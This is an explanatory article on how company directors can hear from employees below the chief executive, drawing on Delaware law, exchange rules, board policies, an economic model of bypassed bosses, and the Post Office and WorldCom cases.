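# Directors' direct access to employees below the chief executive

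## Why boards depend on the chief executive for information

A board of directors holds final authority over a company, charity or similar organisation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the organisation and to whom all other managers ultimately report. Most directors of large companies work part-time. They meet several times a year, read papers written by managers, and learn most of what they know about the organisation from the chief executive, whom they are supposed to judge. One remedy for this dependence is direct access, in which a director and an employee communicate without going through the chief executive.

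### What a board does and what it delegates

The usual reference point in the United States is the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute requires a company's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*, observe that hardly any board manages a company itself. (Laster was then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes; Zeberkiewicz practised corporate law in the state.) Instead, boards choose the officers, approve goals and plans, monitor results and intervene when they think they must. They cannot hand over a few decisions, including those on mergers, changes to the company's charter and the sale of substantially all its assets. They leave nearly everything else to the chief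 executive, who passes most of it on to direct reports, the managers who answer directly to the chief executive.

Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *The Board of Directors* divides the board's work into deciding, monitoring and advising. It adds that laws and bylaws give directors little help with their hardest choice, which is when to move from oversight to intervention, for example by removing the chief executive. A board that intervenes when it shouldn't, or fails to when it should, does a lot of damage, and it has to make the choice with whatever information it has.

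The board also has to decide as a group. A single director cannot hire, fire or instruct anyone. Delaware judges have held since 1915 that every director has a right to be heard by the others before the board decides, and that the others have a right to hear that director's views. So a fact that one director learns from an employee is of limited use until the rest of the board knows and believes it.

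Directors know much less than the managers they oversee, partly because they spend fewer hours on the company and partly because reformers have spent decades filling boards with independent directors. An independent director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company or its managers. Reformers favor such directors because they can judge managers without fear for their own jobs. By about 2007, according to a Saylor Academy chapter, roughly ten of the twelve directors on a typical large American board came from outside management. But an outsider will never understand the business as well as the people who work in it, and a chief executive can mislead a board more easily when no other insider is in the room to notice. The chapter concludes that a board made up mostly of independent directors needs regular contact with senior executives other than the chief executive.

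Giving directors more documents does not close the gap between what they know and what managers know. Hans-Christoph Hirt, who teaches governance at the business school IMD, interviewed chairs and outside directors in Europe and North America for a 2026 article in Board Agenda. One chair described receiving thousands of pages for the audit committee and still relying on conversations with managers to find out which of them mattered. Hirt thinks directors' distance from daily operations protects their independence and perspective, so he does not consider it a defect, but it does mean they work from other people's descriptions.

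### How bad news reaches the boardroom

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes medical pumps finds that six pumps out of 200 stop when their batteries get cold. The engineer tells the team's manager, who has a launch date to meet and reasonably wonders whether the test equipment is at fault. The engineer repeats the test, and two weeks later finds that four pumps out of 200 stop.

The manager now writes in a monthly report to the head of product that cold-weather battery performance is under investigation, but leaves out the number. The head of product receives forty lines like that one, marks the project amber on a one-page summary for the chief executive, and mentions in passing that there is a battery question and a fix looks likely. The chief executive is deciding what to include in the papers for a board meeting five weeks away. The fix may well be in by then, and directors sometimes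 seize on a technical problem they half understand. The board paper describes the launch as on schedule, subject to routine testing, and the board approves the launch.

Nobody in this story lied, and each person had a decent reason for waiting, summarising or leaving something out, but the directors would have had no way of telling that anything was missing. Several of the chairs Hirt interviewed recalled similar cases at the upper end of the chain, in which people below board level had seen something important well before the board could. "Formal channels work, until they don't," one of them said. Laster and Zeberkiewicz describe less innocent behaviour in company deals, where managers who want to avoid a row sometimes delay telling the board or limit what they tell it. The account of the lower steps, from engineer to manager to head of product, is plausible but not backed by evidence here.

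The story also shows that directors may gain little from ordinary direct access, because the staff they talk to are mostly senior. A director who has dinner with the head of product will hear the amber version, which is better than the version in the board paper but still has no number in it. To get the number, someone has to reach the engineer or know enough to ask for the test results.

The last step in the chain differs from the others because the chief executive decides what to tell the board, even when the news is that the chief executive has been misleading colleagues. With a faulty battery, the chief executive has mixed motives and may well decide to tell the board.

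### What a director may legally demand

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers and employees, is "fully protected" from liability. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. A director with solid grounds for thinking that the chief executive is deceiving the board would presumably struggle to meet the good-faith condition. The statute treats employees and officers alike, so directors may rely on an engineer's account as well as on the chief executive's. However, it refers to information "presented to the corporation", so a remark made to one director over coffee may not qualify.

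Section 141(e) protects directors, but a suspicious director also needs a way to get records, which section 220(d) provides. The current text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets any director examine the company's "books and records, and other corporate records" for a purpose related to the director's role. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

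A director's right to inspect records is much stronger than a stockholder's. According to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), Delaware amended section 220 in 2025 to curtail broad inspection by stockholders, and the section now limits them, with some exceptions, to nine kinds of formal document, such as bylaws, minutes and materials that went to the board. The amendment broadened the wording of the directors' right by adding "other corporate records", a phrase that Cogency Global's *Delaware Makes Notable Changes to Its General Corporation Law* identifies as new. Without it, the narrow new definition of "books and records" might have shrunk the directors' right as well.

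A dispute at Morgans Hotel Group clarified how far the right extends. Jason Kalisman, a director, had co-founded the company's largest stockholder, which announced in March 2013 that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. By Kalisman's account, the other directors then began working on a deal to reshape the company's finances and kept it from him. Days before the board voted on the deal, the company's lawyers told him that no transaction was under consideration. On 29 March he received notice of a board meeting the next day, along with eleven documents totaling 385 pages. He objected, but all the other directors voted for the deal.

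Kalisman sued and asked for the legal advice behind the plan. The company claimed that lawyer–client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, applied against him. The judge was Laster, and he mostly sided with Kalisman. A director's right to information is "essentially unfettered in nature", wrote Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, quoting earlier decisions, and a company cannot choose which of its directors get to know things. Nor may it refuse merely because it fears that a director will misuse what he learns. Laster recognised three limits on access to privileged material:

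- the parties may have agreed to a restriction in advance;
- the board may openly set up a committee, with the excluded director's knowledge, and the committee may keep its dealings with its own lawyers to itself;
- the board or a committee may withhold legal advice once a director and the company are so plainly at odds that the director can no longer expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

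He dated the open conflict from the 30 March meeting because the other directors had hidden what they were doing until then. A month later he blocked the deal because of inadequate notice and other procedural failures.

Most chief executives are also directors, so the rule that every director sees what the others see helps them as well as the directors who distrust them. If the board's lawyers interview employees about the chief executive, and the board has not openly formed a committee for this, the chief executive has at least an argument for reading the notes. A chief executive who loses the job but keeps the board seat also keeps the right to inspect. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza company Papa John's, used section 220(d) to investigate his removal as chief executive. In January 2019 the court ordered other directors to hand over messages from their personal email accounts and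 phones, as Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation* recounts. Directors who write to each other about what an employee has told them should probably assume that the chief executive may one day read what they write.

Based on the 2016 case *Chammas v. NavLink*, Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advises directors to ask for what they need rather than for "all communications", which can include everyday exchanges that their right to information does not cover.

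### Does a right to records include a right to question staff?

The law on directors' direct access to employees is unsettled. Section 220(d) covers records and does not mention interviews. The equivalent provision of the D.C. Code, *Inspection of records by directors*, similarly covers "books, records and documents".

The best authority for a wider right is Laster and Zeberkiewicz's article. They list access to information among the core rights of every director, and they include in it "the opportunity to consult with officers, employees, and other agents". They regard the right as clear but are unsure how far a board may restrict a particular director's use of it, especially a director whom one investor has put on the board. An article by a sitting judge carries weight, but it is not a ruling. The decisions they cite on access to information are about documents, legal advice and equal treatment,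 and in none of them did a court order an employee to meet with a director.

The closest thing to such an order came in a case involving the office company WeWork. Two directors, acting as a special committee, had sued the company's largest backer, SoftBank, for dropping a $3 billion offer to buy shares. The board then created a second committee, which concluded that the first had no authority to sue. When the two directors asked how the second committee had come about, the company's managers, led by a chief executive whom SoftBank had chosen, withheld their communications with the company's lawyers. In *In re WeWork Litigation*, Bouchard (2020) ruled that managers cannot do that on their own authority, because the board oversees them. He ordered the company to produce the documents and to make its chief executive and chief legal officer available for questioning under oath. This is about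 as strong a form of a director's right to ask questions as one could want, but it arose in a lawsuit that was already under way, and a director who merely wants to know what is going on in the product department has no such order.

The difference matters because records come from the same management chain as the board's other information. The pump company's files would contain the line about battery performance being under investigation. They would probably contain the test results too, but a director would have to know about the test to look for them. The files may not show what the engineer thought of the results, or whether anybody had pressured the engineer to repeat the test.

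### Asking is not directing

Most quarrels over directors and staff concern the difference between asking an employee for information and giving an employee orders. A director who asks an engineer "What did the cold test show?" is seeking information, but "Don't ship until you've run it again" is an order, which an individual director has no authority to give. If the engineer takes orders from a director as well as from the manager, the chief executive no longer controls the launch, and the board cannot fairly hold the chief executive responsible for it.

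A board can delegate the power to direct staff, but only by acting as a board. The law firm WSGR notes that, in litigation over the broadcaster CBS, the board resolutions that created a special committee had expressly authorised it to work with and direct the company's officers and employees.

In practice, an employee may take a director's "could you look into that for me?" as an order and set aside all other work for three days to prepare an answer. Even a raised eyebrow can be taken as an order. Hirt's interviewees also worried that executives would use informal contact to find a sponsor on the board or bypass their own boss, and that directors would treat one vivid conversation as proof. One chair advised directors to be "a sponge" in these conversations, listening and then deciding whether to take the matter back to the boardroom.

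Hirt also wants the chair, the chief executive and the board to agree on what such contact is for, and suggests asking each time whether the chair or the chief executive knows about it. This is sensible for ordinary oversight, but it stops working when directors have doubts about the chief executive, because telling the chief executive about a conversation may be enough to end it or to expose the employee.

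### The channels and the question

Directors have three main ways to hear from or about the people who run the company without going through the chief executive. In an executive session, directors meet without managers present, and they can call in one employee, such as the head of internal audit, to speak privately. They can also talk to staff on site visits, over dinner or in formal interviews. Finally, they can commission a 360-degree review, which gathers views of the chief executive from subordinates, peers and superiors.

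All three are reasonable ways to understand a business and its managers, but they may not help much when directors have doubts about the chief executive. The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were in that position in November 2023, when they relied on the accounts of senior staff in removing their chief executive. Staff depend on the chief executive for their pay and prospects, and the chief executive often has a say in which of them the directors meet. Hirt found that confident chief executives tend to welcome contact between the board and the next layer of managers, while defensive ones limit or stage-manage it. If that holds generally, direct access will be easiest to get in the companies that need it least. Hirt argues that directors can learn something from whom they are allowed to hear from, including when a chief executive restricts access. But the restriction doesn't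 show them what they are missing, which a board will usually need to know if it wants to dismiss someone.

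## Policies that open, channel or block contact with staff

The law gives directors no clear right to question employees, so boards mostly make their own rules about it. Large American companies publish these rules in their governance guidelines, which describe how the board works. Some guidelines let directors contact anybody freely, while others require the chief executive's approval. The differences matter mainly when a director has begun to doubt the chief executive, because several of the clauses would give the chief executive notice of the conversation or a chance to stop it.

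### From free contact to permission

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership organisation for board members, publishes its own board's guidelines as a starting point for other organisations, particularly nonprofits. The guidelines give directors "complete and open access" to senior managers and staff at all times, provided directors use their judgement about distracting people from their work.

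That wording is about as permissive as such policies get, but the same clause also requires that matters of substance go to the chief executive. A director who writes to anyone else on the staff about such a matter should send the chief executive a copy. For most questions this is ordinary courtesy, but the clause has no exception for questions about the chief executive. If a director writes to ask the head of finance whether the chief executive approved a payment to a relative's firm, that is plainly a matter of substance, and the chief executive should get a copy. Telephoning would avoid the copy, but the chief executive is still supposed to hear about it.

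The sample protocol in *The Managing Up Kit part 6* (White, 2010), meant for executives who want to settle the matter with their boards, narrows access considerably. Before a meeting, directors may approach the senior team about anything in the board papers. They should consult the chief executive before contacting anyone lower down, and the chief executive may "propose an alternative course". At the pump company, where the chief executive wrote the board paper, a director could ask the head of product what "routine testing" meant because the paper mentioned it. To ask the engineer, the director would have to consult the chief executive first.

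White's protocol also covers feedback. Directors may praise executives freely, as long as the praise is not of the "Well done, BUT" kind, but should consult the chief executive before criticising them. White suggests that executives use "the power of the first draft" by writing the protocol before the chair does. This is shrewd advice, but a board that receives such a draft should consider that it may favour the executive who wrote it.

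In *Directors' Communication with Management* (2011), a short part of its rulebook, Bahrain's central bank states that non-executive directors should have "free access" to managers outside board meetings, "through the Chairman of the Audit Committee or CEO". If the only route ran through the chief executive, the chief executive could block access. A worried director can instead go to the audit chair, a fellow director who can also make sure that three people don't question the same manager in one week. This arrangement depends on the audit chair's judgement, and a chair who is close to the chief executive may be no help.

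The Bahraini text also requires the board to encourage attendance by managers whom the chief executive believes directors should meet. This is a reasonable way to introduce likely successors, but it lets the chief executive choose whom to introduce.

### What the New York Stock Exchange requires

A board could also forbid contact altogether, and a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange could apparently do so without breaking the exchange's rules. Section 303A.09 of the exchange's manual requires listed companies to publish governance guidelines that address seven subjects, including "director access to management and, as necessary and appropriate, independent advisors". The rule describes what the guidelines should contain on several of the other subjects, but it adds no such detail on access.

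O'Hare (2022), writing in the *Florida State University Law Review*, classes the section as a disclosure rule, meaning that the company must publish a policy but the board decides its content. In O'Hare's example, a board that does not carry out its yearly self-evaluation must disclose that fact but does not have to explain it. By the same reasoning, guidelines that let directors speak only to the chief executive would satisfy the rule.

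The rule grew out of the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001 after an accounting fraud. Critics faulted Enron's directors for being too cosy with managers and for failing to understand the business. In February 2002 the head of the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked the stock exchanges to review their standards. A committee of the New York exchange produced thirteen recommendations that June. It proposed firm requirements on some points, such as a majority of independent directors, but only disclosure on access to managers. It reasoned that no single set of guidelines would suit every company and that publicity should make directors and managers follow their policies more conscientiously. The regulator approved the rule in November 2003.

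Several organisations that sent the committee comments, including NACD and the Institute of Internal Auditors, favoured a stronger option, "comply or explain", under which a company either follows a standard or explains publicly why it does not. The committee's report did not discuss the idea. O'Hare suspects that the exchange feared losing companies to its competitor Nasdaq, which does not require governance guidelines, but acknowledges that the records are inconclusive.

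O'Hare read the guidelines of the fifty largest American public companies on the 2020 Fortune 500 list and found that only those of Amazon, which is listed on Nasdaq, did not mention access to management. The other 49 grant access, but a clause can do that and still require that a copy of every letter go to the chief executive, so the finding does not show that directors can speak to staff in private. The clauses also typically concern "management", which does not obviously include an engineer who tests batteries.

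The exchange is much firmer about access to internal auditors. NYSE rules require a company's audit committee to meet with them periodically, separately from management, and a company cannot opt out by publishing a different policy. According to the official commentary, separate sessions "may be more productive than joint sessions in surfacing issues". The exchange evidently accepted that some staff will be franker without their bosses present, but internal auditors are the only staff below management for whom it requires separate meetings.

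### The Commonsense Principles

A group of American executives and investors recommend in their *Commonsense Principles of Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) that directors have "unfettered access to management, including those below the CEO's direct reports". Wong (2016), in *Improving the Way Boards, CEOs, and Shareholders Interact*, names Warren Buffett, Jeffrey Immelt and Larry Fink among the group. A revised version of the principles, *Commonsense Principles 2.0*, repeats the recommendation word for word.

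Under both versions, directors should have this access only "as authorized and coordinated by the board". Read generously, this could mean that the board decides once that its members may talk to whomever they like, and someone keeps track of the contacts so that they don't clash. The chief executive would then have no veto and no automatic right to a copy, which would make the clause better than NACD's for a director with doubts. Read more strictly, it could mean that each director needs approval for each contact, so access would depend heavily on who gives that approval.

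If the chair coordinates directors' contact with staff, the coordinator at many companies could be the chief executive. Most of the companies in O'Hare's survey allowed the chief executive to chair the board as well. A director who doubts the chief executive would then have to ask the chief executive for permission to speak to staff. The Principles recommend that a board with a combined chair and chief executive appoint a strong lead independent director, and they list possible duties for this person, such as calling meetings of the independent directors. The list does not include coordinating contact with staff, so a board that adopts a clause giving the chair that role would be wise to add it to the lead director's duties.

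The Principles also recommend that directors meet employees to judge how strong the next generation of managers is. This is probably the most common reason boards want contact, and it creates a problem because the employees know that the directors are judging them.

### The case for restricting contact

Directors can divide authority even when they give no orders. If a director tells the head of sales that the discounts look too deep, a month after the chief executive approved them, the head of sales has to guess whom to please. White's rule about criticism is a good answer because it lets directors ask about the discounts but stops them from becoming a second source of performance reviews.

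Ambitious deputies are harder to deal with. Directors choose the next chief executive, so a deputy who wants the job will treat any conversation with them as an interview. If the heads of finance and operations both want it, the head of finance might tell a director over dinner that operations is a mess. This may be true, but the head of finance gains if the director believes it, and the head of operations isn't there to respond. A chief executive who works with both of them every day can better judge who is exaggerating.

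Answering directors' questions also takes staff time. Ten outside directors who each ask the staff one question a week will ask 520 in a year. If each answer takes half a day to prepare, the answers will take 260 days, or roughly one employee's working year.

Open contact may also affect what the chief executive tells the board. A chief executive who expects directors to check each statement with staff has some reason to stop sharing early worries, such as a suspicion that a product's batteries might be faulty, and to wait until they have a polished account. The board would then hear more from employees but less, or later, from the chief executive, who knows the most. It would lose little if the chief executive had been giving it only polished accounts before.

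Wasted time and gossip heard at dinner are good reasons to limit how directors use their access, but weaker reasons to give the chief executive control of it. An audit chair can deal with the wasted time by keeping a list of who is asking what, and a director can check the gossip by also talking to the head of operations.

### Do bosses who can be bypassed hire weaker deputies?

Friebel and Raith (2004) make a less obvious case for closing the channel in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*. They argue that when subordinates can go over their boss's head, the boss has a reason to hire poor ones. An earlier version, *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (2000), describes the model in detail.

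The model has three people: a top manager, a boss in the middle, and a deputy whom the boss hires. The boss and the deputy may each be strong or weak, and the top manager sees only their joint results. If the deputy is strong and the boss is weak, the deputy tries to prove this to the top manager. The probability that the message gets through depends on how open the organisation is. If it does get through, the top manager promotes the deputy into the boss's job. If no message arrives, the top manager keeps the boss after good results and brings in someone new after bad ones.

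In an example with invented numbers, the job is worth 100 to a weak boss who has a weak deputy. With a strong deputy it is worth 130, because the team does better. But under open contact, a strong deputy replaces the boss 40% of the time, and a boss who loses the job gets nothing.

| The boss hires | Contact open | Contact closed |
|---|---|---|
| A weak deputy | 100 | 100 |
| A strong deputy | 0.6 × 130 = 78 | 130 |

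When directors can contact staff, the boss hires the weak deputy, who is worth 100 to the boss, because the risk of replacement reduces the strong deputy's value to 78. When contact is closed, the boss hires the strong deputy. The boss switches to the weak deputy when the risk of replacement reaches about 23%, because the strong deputy is worth 130 without that risk, and 77% of 130 is about 100.

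The model has the same tipping point in general form. A weak boss gets good results with probability *q*(weak) if the deputy is weak and *q*(strong) if the deputy is strong. The deputy's message gets through with probability φ. The boss keeps the job with probability *q*(weak) after hiring a weak deputy and (1 − φ) × *q*(strong) after hiring a strong one. Leaving aside the cost of searching for candidates, the boss prefers a weak deputy when φ exceeds 1 − *q*(weak)/*q*(strong).

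Open contact can defeat its own purpose if every weak boss responds by hiring a weak deputy. The organisation then has worse teams, and the top manager learns nothing because weak bosses have no strong deputies to speak up. Strong bosses don't avoid strong deputies, because they have nothing to fear from them. In the model, a deputy can prove only that they are better than the boss, and a strong boss's deputy never is.

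In Friebel and Raith's model, closing the channel completely is better than opening it completely if three conditions all hold: the top manager has no say in whom the boss hires, future results count no more than present ones, and open contact has no other benefits. They do not conclude that organisations should always close the channel, and often something in between is best.

The paper is about middle managers, but if a board takes the top manager's place and a chief executive takes the boss's, the paper's conditions seem less likely to hold. Boards appoint a company's officers, or at least approve them, so a chief executive cannot fill the senior team with mediocre people without the board's knowledge. Replacing a bad chief executive may improve results for many years. Directors can also learn plenty from staff that has nothing to do with who deserves which job, such as how many pumps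 stopped in the cold.

Other features of the model favour blocking contact. The more the boss stands to lose, the less open the best arrangement is, and chief executives have a lot to lose. Control over hiring does not remove the problem, because a boss can still hold a good deputy back, such as by giving bad evaluations, taking credit for the deputy's ideas or withholding information.

Friebel and Raith also consider paying severance to a boss who is replaced despite good results. In the illustration, a payment of 55 would make the boss indifferent between the two deputies (0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 55 = 100), and a larger one would make the boss prefer the strong deputy. They find that severance works when the boss's job is not worth too much more than the alternatives. Otherwise, the payment costs the company more than the better deputy brings in.

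The mechanism is believable and probably familiar to most people who have worked in an office. But the 2000 version is a theoretical paper with no data on whether companies with open contact hire worse managers. It also assumes that the deputy's message is always true, which excludes the case of a scheming head of finance who lies.

### What a closed channel hides

An obvious objection is that closing the channel protects a weak boss. In the illustration, closing contact gives the company a strong deputy but leaves the weak boss in charge. The top manager can still dismiss the boss for bad results, so closure benefits bosses whose results are good. For a board, that would include a chief executive who misleads colleagues or directors while the company is doing well. The accounts will not reveal this, and the direct reports are the people most likely to have noticed.

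The hiring argument is also considerably weaker when the boss is dishonest rather than incompetent. In Friebel and Raith's model, hiring a weak deputy protects the boss because only a strong deputy can show that the boss is weak. They note that if any deputy could expose a bad boss, hiring a poor one would offer no protection. Often any deputy can expose dishonesty. A mediocre head of finance who has kept the emails can show that the chief executive lied about a payment just as well as a brilliant one can. A dishonest chief executive would do better to hire people who are loyal or who have secrets of their own, and might want to do so whatever the guidelines allow.

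So the model gives a board some reason to be careful about inviting deputies to compare themselves with the chief executive, but much less reason to stop them from reporting that the chief executive has deceived someone. A policy could separate the two, for instance by sending opinions about performance through the chief executive and questions of honesty to the audit chair. The clauses from NACD and White don't make this distinction.

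### Blocking contact without a written rule

A chief executive can keep directors and staff apart without a written rule against contact. Friebel and Raith mention separate floors, closed doors and meetings by appointment only. Top managers can also get a reputation for ignoring or punishing people who complain about their bosses. The paper quotes a management textbook on David Edwards, a manager at Citicorp who found illegal banking practices, raised them with his boss without success and eventually went to the board. According to the textbook, the directors stopped the practices and fired Edwards for being disruptive. Employees who heard the story would have had reason to distrust any policy that allowed them to contact directors.

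A more recent case comes from the Post Office, a state-owned British company. It had prosecuted subpostmasters, who run its branches, over shortfalls that appeared in its computer system, Horizon. In July 2013 the forensic accountants Second Sight reported bugs that cast doubt on the data. Susan Crichton, the general counsel (chief lawyer), prepared a paper on the subject for the 16 July board meeting, and the agenda listed her and a colleague as speakers.

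According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's transcript for 23 April 2024, Crichton waited outside the room for the company secretary to call her in, as presenters normally did, but she never got in. She remembered the secretary telling her that the directors had finished the discussion and didn't need her. She later said she had stood there for an hour.

Paula Vennells, the chief executive, presented the subject instead. According to the minutes, she told directors that the report had been challenging but had also highlighted positive things, that the number of cases was tiny and that the review had found no systemic problems with Horizon. The directors worried about claims of wrongful prosecution. They asked Vennells whether Crichton was "in any way implicated in the prosecutions", and whether Vennells had considered replacing the person in charge of the work, which Crichton took to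 mean her. Crichton had not known that they would discuss her.

The directors had Crichton's paper, which warned that the company would need to disclose the Second Sight report in 5 per cent of cases and mentioned possible civil suits over wrongful convictions. A separate document in the same board pack listed subpostmasters whom the company was still prosecuting. Crichton told the inquiry that, even at the time, she was surprised by how little the board discussed the connection. The directors had most of the information in writing, but Crichton, the employee best placed to explain how it fitted together, was outside the room.

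The evidence points to the chair, Alice Perkins, rather than the chief executive, Vennells, as the person who kept Susan Crichton outside the board meeting. Ng (2024), in *Post Office lawyer ‘made to sit outside board meeting’*, reports Vennells's testimony that she expected Crichton to come in until Perkins told her, minutes beforehand, that she had decided "to stand Susan down". Vennells denied taking over the paper to keep Crichton's opinion from the board. The Law Gazette also reports that Crichton stayed outside on Perkins's instruction. Perkins suggested to the inquiry that directors were going to criticise Crichton and that she had wanted them to be able to speak openly.

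That is a respectable reason for keeping an employee out of a discussion about her own performance, but it does not explain why the board couldn't have heard her on Horizon first. The case also shows a weakness in clauses that make the board or its chair responsible for coordinating contact. Because the chair had decided against it, the board would probably not have heard Crichton under the Commonsense Principles either, unless another director had insisted.

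The evidence conflicts on what the board missed by not hearing from Crichton. She testified that before the meeting she had told Vennells to expect many successful claims over past prosecutions. Vennells said she had no memory of this and asked why, in that case, the paper had put the figure at 5 per cent. The directors missed a much graver warning than the one in their papers if Crichton's account is right, but mainly the chance to ask questions if Vennells's is.

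On 17 July, the day after the board meeting, Crichton received worrying legal advice from Simon Clarke about Gareth Jenkins, an expert witness on Horizon. By 24 July she had also met privately with Alasdair Marnoch, who chaired the audit committee, to take him through the work under way. She thought that she had raised the safety of the convictions with him, and that she had flagged the advice to Vennells at some point, though she could not remember when. Despite the meeting with Marnoch, the advice seems not to have reached Perkins, who chaired the board. Perkins told the inquiry that she could not understand why a general counsel would receive such advice and not share it.

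The inquiry's chair had not ruled on any of this by the summer of 2026. Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the volumes on Horizon's history were still some months from completion. According to the Law Gazette, Crichton had effectively left her job by the end of September 2013. Vennells had written in a meeting note that Crichton "was possibly more loyal to her professional conduct ...".

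## Meetings of directors without managers

Alice Perkins said she kept Susan Crichton outside the Post Office boardroom so that directors could speak openly. Boards hold executive sessions for the same reason, but the chief executive leaves as well. The name is confusing because the executives leave, but "executive" here refers to making decisions, according to NACD's *Executive Sessions* (2024).

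### How a session runs

Most boards seem to hold sessions without managers on the same day as full board meetings. In *Survey Results*, a 2006 survey on the website TheCorporateCounsel.net, 50 of 80 respondents said their boards did so after every meeting, and another ten said before every meeting. The survey is old and small, but *Executive Sessions* (2023), from the American law firm Perkins Coie, still recommends a session at each board meeting. Some companies commit to fewer sessions, such as the retailer BJ's, which sets a minimum of two a year according to its investor page, *Board of Directors*.

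Seven of the boards in the survey met alone only when they felt the need. This works badly for directors with doubts, because calling a session alerts the chief executive. Even when sessions are regular, their length can reveal the directors' concerns. One chief executive told Rock (*Executive sessions and CEO anxiety*) that he judged his standing by how long the directors stayed in the room. Five minutes meant that he was fine, and after 45 he was "really nervous". A board that usually finishes in five minutes therefore can't discuss the chief executive for an hour without alerting him or her, so it should hold long sessions even when it has little to discuss.

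A lead director or non-executive chair normally runs the session. If the board has neither, Rock explains, the head of the nominating and governance committee may run it, or the outside directors may take turns in alphabetical order. Rock notes that someone who is both chair and chief executive may prefer turns, because no single director then builds up a rival position. A board with doubts about the chief executive should probably want the same director to lead each time, because a director who leads one session in ten has little chance to notice that the same worry keeps coming up.

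NACD's list of usual subjects for these meetings includes executives' pay and performance, succession, mergers, lawsuits and the board's own conduct. Often the meetings have no agenda, and the directors discuss whatever any of them wants to raise.

Records of these conversations tend to be sparse. In the 2006 survey, 68 of 79 respondents reported that every employee left when the audit committee met privately, including the corporate secretary, who would normally take the minutes. Unless a director takes them instead, there is no record. A board that may dismiss its chief executive must be able to show when it met and what it decided. But a chief executive who is also a director may later have a right to read the notes, so the directors have good reason not to record which employee told them what.

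After directors meet without managers, somebody has to tell the chief executive the result. Under one company's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), the lead director presides over these sessions and is the main link between the non-management directors and the chair. On most subjects, the lead director can pass on what the others said. But suppose a director of the pump company has heard from the engineer that four pumps out of 200 stopped in the cold. If the lead director reports that the board is worried about four pumps, the chief executive will know that one of the few people who have seen the number has talked. Asking for the results of all the "routine testing" mentioned in the board paper would produce the same documents without casting suspicion on anyone.

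### What the exchanges require

The New York Stock Exchange's rule on executive sessions, section 303A.03 of its manual, came out of the same post-Enron review as its rule on governance guidelines. NYSE's *Corporate Governance Rule Proposals* (2002) required non-management directors to meet "at regularly scheduled executive sessions without management". The exchange said a regular schedule would improve communication among these directors and keep people from drawing conclusions when a session was called.

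The proposal also required companies to publish a way for "interested parties" to contact the presiding director or the non-management directors as a group. The amended text in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003) added that these parties should be able to do so confidentially. "Interested parties" is broad enough to include employees, so the rule on directors' meetings also gave staff a possible way to contact directors.

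*Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Weil, describes several differences between the current requirements of the two main American exchanges.

| | New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets | Non-management directors | Independent directors |
| How often | Regularly; if directors who are not independent attend, the independent ones must also meet alone at least once a year | Regularly; at least twice a year is the recommended minimum |
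| Who presides | A non-management director; the company publishes the name or the method of selection | No rule |
| Internal audit department | Compulsory | No rule |

NACD gives one session a year as the New York Stock Exchange minimum, but that figure applies only to the separate meeting of independent directors. Non-management directors are a broader group, made up of everyone on the board who is not an officer of the company. That can include the chief executive's sister or the retired chief executive who picked the present one. Other directors may hold back in front of such a person, or find that their remarks are repeated outside the meeting. Nasdaq's rule excludes these people from the sessions it requires.

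The New York Stock Exchange required directors to meet without managers but left their access to staff to each company's guidelines. A 1982 draft by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that proposes legal reforms, went further. It would have let independent directors interview staff, so that they could gather information without going through senior executives. The institute revised the draft after sharp criticism. In *A Critique of the NYSE's Director Independence Listing Standards*, Bainbridge complained in 2002 that the exchange's proposals recycled failed ideas, chiefly from that draft.

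Bainbridge also argued that the evidence for independent directors was mixed, but that evidence concerns who sits on a board, not whether directors meet without managers. The effect of these meetings would be hard to isolate because nearly all large listed American companies have to hold them, which leaves few companies for comparison. Boards probably also meet for longer when something is already wrong, so long meetings could be linked to dismissals without causing them.

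### Comparing doubts at WorldCom

Directors who meet alone can share doubts that each has kept private, as OpenAI's directors did in their talks in 2023, but they can't learn facts from each other that none of them knows. Both points are illustrated by WorldCom, an American telephone company whose fraud came to light in June 2002. Three new directors then investigated the fraud, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) drew on interviews with 13 of the 15 people who had served on the board since 2000. They could not interview the other two, chief executive Bernard Ebbers and chief financial officer Scott Sullivan.

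WorldCom's board held what it called executive sessions. Employees who were not directors usually left, but Ebbers was a director and ran the sessions. Generally nobody took official notes. At a session in September 2000, Ebbers and Sullivan presented a plan to issue a separate class of shares for the slow-growing businesses. One director, James Allen, compared this to hiding manure in a closet, where it would still smell. Another later told the investigators that he had opposed the plan too, but the board approved it unanimously.

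Other directors had more serious doubts. From September 2000 the company lent Ebbers money and guaranteed his debts so that he would not have to sell his WorldCom shares to satisfy his banks. Stiles Kellett and Max Bobbitt, who chaired the compensation and audit committees, both believed Ebbers lied at a board meeting about who had proposed the loans. Kellett kept quiet because he didn't want to confront Ebbers in front of the others. Bobbitt backed Ebbers's version to spare him embarrassment. In January 2002 another director, Judith Areen, threatened to resign because she thought Ebbers was the wrong person to lead the company, but he persuaded her to stay until the annual meeting.

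The outside directors first met without Ebbers on 16 April 2002, by telephone. Kellett and Bobbitt called the meeting because Ebbers was stalling over security for the loans, which by then came to about $400 million. On 26 April the outside directors met in Washington, and those present voted unanimously that he should go. Their complaints included that he had had no strategy since a merger failed two years earlier, that investors had lost confidence in him, and that Bobbitt had seen him ignore major customers at a company event.

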